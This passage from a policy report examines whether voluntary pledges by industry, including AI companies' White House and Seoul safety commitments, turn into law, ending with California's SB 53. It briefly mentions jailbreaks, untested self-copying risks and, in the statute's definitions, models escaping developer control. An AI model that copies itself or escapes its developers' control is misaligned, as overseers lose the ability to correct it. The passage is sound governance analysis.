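Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and report on their progress, but they set no numerical target for reducing disinformation. The Commission had warned that it might regulate if the results were disappointing. In 2020 its officials found that the companies' reports were too inconsistent to compare. In June 2022, 34 signatories agreed on a stronger code with 44 commitments.

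Meanwhile, EU lawmakers were finishing the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including to elections and public debate. Following a code is one way to do that. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023, three months before these duties began to apply to it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's legal obligations remained.

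In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Signing is still voluntary, but a very large platform that signs must now pay outside auditors to check every year whether it keeps its commitments.

The law here imposed a general duty to deal with the risk but left the specific promises optional. By this report's scoring, most of those promises therefore stalled, even though the subject is now regulated. Twitter could abandon the promises but was still bound by the duty. Google took a similar but smaller step in January 2025, shortly before the recognition, when it told the Commission that it would drop the code's commitments on fact-checking. Companies may therefore promise less as their promises gain legal weight. The EU has since used a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI models, with binding duties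 in the AI Act and a voluntary code for meeting them.

### Chemicals: a hundred practices and no target

American chemical companies' voluntary commitments mostly covered procedures rather than results. Their trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies had to adopt the programme to remain members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but none stated how far a company had to cut its pollution. Each company set its own targets, much as the Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so.

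In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), two business-school researchers, King and Lenox, tested whether the programme worked. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, which American factories have to file if they handle listed toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, 130 of which were in the programme in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between that estimate and its actual emissions.

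Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because the effect lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were more confident that membership hadn't sped up improvement.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member company could have pointed to real progress that had nothing to do with the programme. King and Lenox could see this only because the law required non-members to report their emissions too.

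The programme later became stricter without becoming law. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King adds that the association designed a system to discipline companies that didn't comply, and that newer research suggested the changes had helped. He also says, citing a federal report, that his own study had a direct role in these changes, so he has some stake in the claim that they worked.

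Responsible Care operated in dozens of countries, and national associations ran it very differently. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) compares Canada with France. Canadian companies in the early 1980s faced boycotts, local opposition and the threat of new legislation. From 1993, teams of four, including two people from outside the industry, assessed each Canadian plant. When the French industry adopted its version in 1990, it had suffered no recent major accident and faced no threat of legislation. It only recommended the codes and let companies report on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque expected the French version to have little effect. The comparison suggests that companies accept outside checks when they are under pressure, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

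### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Networks of participants drew up the pledges and the Department of Health approved them. The health secretary promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

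The networks monitored themselves to varying degrees. Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues did preparatory work for an outside evaluation in *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (2012). They noted that the food and alcohol industries faced no specific threat of legislation, although many of those involved understood that legislation was an option.

Several prominent health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the British Heart Foundation, refused to take part because they found the pledges vague. The Association of Directors of Public Health pulled out in 2013. The RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* recounts these objections but adds that it was still too early in 2015 for a full evaluation. The objections are therefore evidence that the scheme was poorly designed, but they don't show that its results were poor.

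The Deal as a whole never became law, but at least one of its dozens of pledges did. Restaurant and café chains promised in 2011 to show calorie counts, and English law has required large food businesses to do so since April 2022. The pledge may have contributed little to that law, because legislators had plenty of other reasons to worry about obesity during the eleven years in between.

### The RSPB's count of 161 schemes

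In 2015 the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, concluded that voluntary approaches are "rarely if ever an effective substitute" for regulation or taxes. The charity campaigns for strong environmental law, so this conclusion supported its position. But its researchers set out their scoring rules in detail, and three outside academics reviewed a draft.

The researchers searched the web for voluntary schemes and found enough information to judge 161 of them. About two-thirds dealt with the environment, and over half came from EU countries. They scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on whether companies met the targets, whether the targets were ambitious enough for the policy goal, and how much of the industry took part. For example, a scheme got 0 on the first criterion if companies met half of their targets or fewer. The researchers then multiplied the three scores, so a zero on any criterion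 gave the scheme zero overall.

An example like the RSPB's own shows the reason for multiplying. Suppose a government wants pollution to fall by 20%. Half of an industry's companies, all of equal size, promise to cut theirs by that much, and four-fifths of those companies keep the promise. The industry's pollution falls by only 8%.

By this method, 82% of the schemes scored zero. Of the schemes the researchers could judge on each point, 64% did badly on meeting their targets, 78% on ambition and 57% on participation.

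The data behind these numbers are limited. The researchers could score only 16% of the schemes on all three points, and they sometimes had to rely on newspaper articles or companies' own reports. They also usually couldn't tell whether a scheme had caused the changes they observed.

The most useful result for the ratchet hypothesis is that schemes did better when they had a supporting law or tax, or a credible threat of regulation. Of those schemes, 34% avoided a low score on everything assessed, compared with 8% of the others. But the others include many for which the researchers found no information about threats, so the real difference could be smaller or larger. The RSPB measured how well schemes performed but didn't record how many later became law.

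### Four conditions, and two ways they can work out

The same four conditions keep coming up in these cases and in the two reviews:

1. **A measurable target.** The Commission could say that the car makers had missed 140 g/km. Nobody could have said that a chemical company had missed its target under Responsible Care, because the company chose the target.
2. **Monitoring that doesn't depend on the companies.** Bryden and colleagues recommend independent verification, and so does the RSPB.
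3. **A deadline.** Without one, a company that has done little can always say that it is still working on it.
4. **A credible threat of law.** The threat has to come from someone who can carry it out. The Commission could propose a regulation itself.

These conditions make companies more likely to keep a promise, and make it easier to legislate if they don't. Belgium's battery makers, one of the cases in Bryden and colleagues' review, agreed in 1997 to collect and recycle used batteries. If they missed their targets, they would have to pay a fine and an environmental tax the following year. They met the targets or came close every time, so they avoided the tax. The car makers also faced a clear target and a threat, but they missed the target and legislation followed. We therefore can't tell from a credible threat whether a pledge will become binding law, but such a threat makes it less likely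 that companies can neglect a pledge for years without consequences.

Some of the AI pledges meet this standard better than others. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline and is easy to check, but the promise to halt has no date and leaves the judgement to the company.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

If the car agreement and the disinformation code count as pledges that became binding law, and Responsible Care and the Responsibility Deal count as pledges that didn't, the rate is two out of four. Even if these four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

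These cases are not a random sample. Researchers write about agreements that left good records, and pledges that led to laws are especially easy to find. The European Union (2009), for instance, recounts the car makers' promises in the preamble to its regulation. Pledges that companies quietly forgot leave far fewer records. Including other cases could shift the count either way. Cordes mentions an EU programme on air pollution that began with car makers' pledges and became law. She also describes toy makers who offered to stop using softened PVC days before the Commission was due to vote on an emergency ban. The Commission banned some of the toys anyway, but it would be odd to count this as a pledge that became law, since the ban was already under way when the toy makers made their offer.

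The answer also depends on the cutoff date. The car agreement was still voluntary in 2005, and the agreement on calorie counts was voluntary until 2022. Both took eleven years to become law, whereas the White House commitments are a little over three years old.

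## How far companies kept their promises

Unlike the European car makers' target, most of the AI companies' promises contain no number or date, so anyone checking whether a company had kept a promise first had to decide what would count as keeping it.

### The White House commitments: 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They judged all sixteen signatories on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total. They accepted only evidence that each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. Two of the four researchers judged every case separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. All four then settled the rest together. They attributed much of the disagreement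 to the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53% in the preprint and 52% in the abstract of the conference version, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

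| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Bounties and outside reports of flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

The 92% for watermarks is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, so they passed automatically. Apple did make such models and scored zero.

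Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the best (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) met only two of the three indicators. Palantir is one of the eleven in the paper's text, but the tables give it full marks. If the tables are right, ten companies scored zero and the average for weight security rises to 23%. The overall average would change by less than one percentage point.

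The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If they are right, part of the score reflects what companies would have done anyway. King and Lenox tested Responsible Care by comparing members with non-members. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that never signed, so their study can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did.

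### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that a company had done what the indicator describes, so a company could score zero on something it had done. The companies promised to guard their model weights, but they never promised to explain how, and a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Meta could therefore have scored zero on weight security with either excellent security or very little. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security would be unwise. But since at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, they think the others could say more without helping an attacker.

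A zero on the indicators for public reporting comes much closer to a broken commitment than a zero on the others, because the companies promised to publish these reports. All sixteen had described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may not have broken their promise, because they may have released no model that the commitments covered.

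Companies could also score a point too easily. When the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for a minimal step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could cite an agreement to share non-public information with the government. True compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

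Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had already described the same looseness in the summer of 2024. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies technically met most commitments but often did so weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all ran bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought that even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied with the promise. He also reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments mention by name. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber skills, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

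### Seoul: twelve frameworks from twenty companies

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, each Seoul signatory either had a safety framework or it didn't.

The count closest to that date is in an early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the signatories. Eleven of the twenty had published a framework, though xAI's was still a draft. Seven had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had a framework that covered only AI that runs on its devices. Four of the twenty had joined just before the summit, so it is fairer to count only the original sixteen, which had had almost nine months. Ten of them had published a framework.

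Nvidia soon followed, and METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks by March. The total has hardly changed since. In a later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the other six companies still had no framework, and IBM and Samsung were still in between. In March 2026, Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also counted twelve companies with a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, covers two of the companies that missed the deadline. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

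The deadline nevertheless seems to have had some effect. METR's August 2024 review compared three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its review seven months later compared twelve. Companies may have been more willing to publish because a framework takes little effort to write and doesn't commit them to any particular threshold.

These counts don't measure the quality of the frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, tried to assess it in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had left at least one part of the promise unfulfilled, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. The graders thought the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete everywhere, even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

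Six original signatories have no full framework on METR's list, the same number as failed, so they are probably the same companies. If so, four of the ten companies that did publish still fell short of what they had promised. The letter grades depend on one campaigning organisation's idea of a good policy. The complaint about thresholds is more serious, because the promise to halt a dangerous model depends entirely on them, and no one can show that a company has broken that promise if its thresholds are unclear.

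### Late reports and new conditions

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a model does less good when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others, and OpenAI itself decides when that has happened.

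Google and OpenAI had promised the White House a report on every significant new model, but the promise set no deadline and let the companies decide which models were significant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model card, which contains the safety results, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

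By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some had made it conditional on what competitors do. The institute's seven outside reviewers also found it hard to tell who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a model without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Anthropic got the highest overall grade of the nine companies, a C+.

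Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a good reason to discount the letter grades, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release model weights openly, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair objection, but it doesn't explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline.

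### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework, and the company used to call it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

That commitment had always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

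The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company loosened other parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it raised the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger before it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model. It first put ASL-3 into effect that month.

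Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved its most demanding safeguards into the second group. It now promises to delay a model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
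- All its leading competitors can already make such a case. It will then delay until it matches them.

Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Neither applies in a close race with a careless rival.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models had appeared before the trials ended. The strongest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND that calls security against the most capable state hackers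 "currently not possible". The company also said that the federal government had moved slowly on safety and was more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's main argument for withdrawing its promise to pause is that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

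Karnofsky, who had argued publicly for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its reasons for going ahead despite any remaining danger. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. The company also promised a public list of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

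Critics mostly objected that the change damaged trust. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. The blogger also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

Williams and Freund were also negative at first. They point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release will get far less attention. They later took a mildly favourable view because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept. But they add that if the real problem is collective action, then by its own reasoning Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

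Their point about honesty is a good defence of Anthropic's conduct, but they concede that the company probably wouldn't have paused, so it does little to support voluntary promises as a way to control risk. Conditional promises did well in Han and colleagues' model, but developers there faced a penalty for breaking a commitment, and no such penalty exists here.

Not every later change weakened the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, five of them from February to July 2026. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, demand an outside review of a Risk Report. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations that its two promises don't cover. This describes an attitude, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

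Anthropic can argue that it still complies with its Seoul commitments because it explained the change publicly and at length, as the Seoul text in AGORA requires. Under the scoring used here, its promise to halt still counts as reversed because the company weakened it.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute notes, each wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to stop first, although each had promised in Seoul to stop on its own under certain conditions.

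### Do broken promises help a law?

Broken promises support the ratchet hypothesis only if its supporters expected them. Christiano did expect some developers to refuse to make commitments, so the companies that published nothing can fairly count as part of the argument for a law. Anthropic's retreat is harder to count as support. The company had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy and improve on its safeguards. Rivals did copy Anthropic's document, but Anthropic and at least three of them later weakened the most important promise in it.

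The timing of the retreat doesn't show whether companies made their promises to prevent laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both added or widened conditions on their promises after a government hostile to regulation took office, as one would expect if the promises were meant to prevent laws. But both also cited competition from rivals, which gives companies the same incentive to weaken their promises. Anthropic gave the political climate and its competitors as reasons in the same document, so its own account doesn't separate the two explanations.

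Poor compliance doesn't automatically lead to a law. Wang and colleagues drew the more modest conclusion that governments should ask for better pledges that are precise, suit each company's business, and include public reports that outsiders can verify. Chris Painter of METR went further, telling Transformer in 2024 that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

The promise to publish a framework has the strongest case for becoming law. Twelve companies had shown they could do it at a tolerable cost, while several others had missed the deadline or ignored it. Legislators could use the existing frameworks as a model and require the remaining companies to publish their own. Most of the leading developers had little reason to fight such a law, because they already did what it would require.

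The promise to halt is in a worse position. When companies weaken it, supporters of a law expect less from the promise, so *P* falls in *V* − *P* > *C* and a law becomes more valuable. But *C*, the cost of winning the law, probably rises too. Drafters no longer have a firm industry practice to copy, and Anthropic, the company best known for safety, has argued publicly that one company halting alone could make the world less safe. A law that bound every competitor would answer that argument, and Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. But a state or national law can't fully bind every competitor, because some are abroad.

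California's legal duty to publish a framework took effect in January 2026. Less than two months later, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause but continued to publish. This fits the idea that a promise lasts better once it becomes a legal duty, but the evidence is weak because halting a model is a far greater burden on a company than publishing a document.

The AI companies' poor compliance gave campaigners an argument for binding law, but it didn't oblige any official to act. The governments that collected the promises had not warned the companies that a law would follow if they fell short, whereas the European Commission had given the car makers that warning.

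## California: from published safety frameworks to a statute

California enacted an AI safety law on its second attempt. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, went well beyond anything the companies had promised, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety.

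### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff wrote for the later bill, summarises what the first one would have done:

- Before training a model, a developer needed a safety protocol, protection against hackers and the ability to shut the whole system down.
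- Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- An outside auditor would check whether the developer had obeyed the law.
- A new state board would update the definition of a covered model and set auditing standards.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

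If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger, the developer could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

The ban on releasing dangerous models is the closest California has come to making the Seoul promise to halt compulsory. Wiener introduced his bill three months before the Seoul summit, so he didn't copy the ban from the promise. The ban was stricter than the promise because the law set the standard instead of the company, and a court could have disagreed with the company's judgement.

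Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

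If pledges had headed off this law, the veto message would be a natural place to find evidence of it. Newsom could have argued that the Seoul commitments, then four months old, made the bill unnecessary, but he doesn't do so in the long passages that the committee reproduces. This is only moderately strong evidence against the preemption theory, because a governor can leave his real reasons out of a veto message.

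### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the group. They published the final version on 17 June 2025 and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, citing tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also recommended an incident-reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. It argued that whistleblowers needed wider protection, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law.

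The group wanted outsiders to do the verification and called third-party risk assessment "essential". It reasoned that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they don't fully understand their own technology. Commenters on a March 2025 draft warned that the field was immature, with few agreed standards and evaluators who struggled to get access to the models.

### What changed between July and September

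SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

A week later he also agreed to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill still lacked the independent checks the working group had called for, and compared relying on developers' self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, a start date that gave the auditing industry about four years to grow. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and identified any part of the protocol too unclear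 to judge compliance. The attorney general would have received a summary.

Lawmakers removed the audit duty from the bill over the summer. By 11 September, the committee was listing this removal first among the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Senate approved the final version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| | July version, with the committee's amendments | Final text |
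|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Duty regarding the framework | Write, implement and publish it, "in specific detail" | Write, implement, comply with and publish it |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
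| Model crosses a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Penalty for a minor, unknowing violation | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first one | Up to $1 million, with no correction period |

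Most of these changes weakened the bill, but not all. The final text expressly requires a company to comply with its own framework, which the July text did not, and makes failure to comply a ground for a penalty. The maximum fine for a late document also rose a hundredfold, although the attorney general and the courts are supposed to take the severity of the violation into account. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

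Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blames lobbying by the technology industry for the weaker bill, and the committee's account supports this. The audit was the duty furthest from what companies already did, so its removal fits the idea that lawmakers find it easier to copy an industry's practice than to go beyond it. There is less support for the idea that companies use promises to ward off laws, because in the part of their letter that the committee quotes, the trade groups don't argue that voluntary frameworks make a law unnecessary. They object to the size threshold, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the fines.

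### The findings on voluntary frameworks

American statutes often open with findings, in which legislators explain why they are acting. The findings in the July version of SB 53 stated that artificial intelligence developers "have already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols" and to releasing the results of their risk assessments.

In the final finding of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" and calls this an industry best practice. But it says that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, so "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary.

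This is direct evidence of copying, since legislators cite the voluntary practice as their model and its patchy adoption as their reason for making it compulsory. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the duty to publish and follow a protocol was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

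The law's findings don't mention the White House or Seoul pledges. Some companies published frameworks before any government asked them to, so those early documents may have influenced the law more than the pledges did. In 2024, the legislature was already willing to pass a much stricter bill that didn't rely on companies' own frameworks, so the frameworks probably influenced what the law requires more than whether California passed one.

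### What SB 53 requires

The act defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The revenue threshold goes against the advice of the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The trade groups quoted this passage against the bill. The threshold also probably exempts some of the smaller companies that missed the Seoul deadline, although the legislature said it was acting because companies' reporting was inconsistent. The revenue test was first set at $100 million,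 the same figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal for transparency rules.

The main duties apply to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

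A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and internal governance. Most of these subjects also appear in the White House or Seoul commitments. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

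It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the White House promise to publish such reports, this duty has a deadline, and a company can't avoid it by declaring that a model isn't at the frontier, because the act defines frontier models by computation. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be harder to defend now, if the model passed the threshold. But Google might argue that an experimental release doesn't count, since the act exempts releases whose main purpose is developing or evaluating the model.

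All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but from January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

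A developer may not retaliate against an employee who works on critical safety risks for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes contractors as protected too, but legislators removed their protection before the final vote.

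Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty. The penalty clause mentions only large developers. A smaller frontier developer still has to report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

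The text contains no start date for these duties. Under the state constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after its enactment, so the duties start on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, gives the same date. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* wrongly gives a date in 2025.

### Enforcing a document that the company writes

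The Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards. The bill mainly requires a company to follow a document that the company itself writes and can rewrite. A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the order of events.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion promises in its safety framework that outside experts will spend four weeks testing the safeguards of any model that crosses its biological-weapons threshold. A new model crosses the threshold just as a rival is about to launch.

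**The company breaks its framework.** It leaves the text unchanged but gives the experts one week and releases the model on 1 March. Failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. If the company also claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, that false statement is a separate violation. Each violation can cost it up to $1 million, which it earns in less than two hours.

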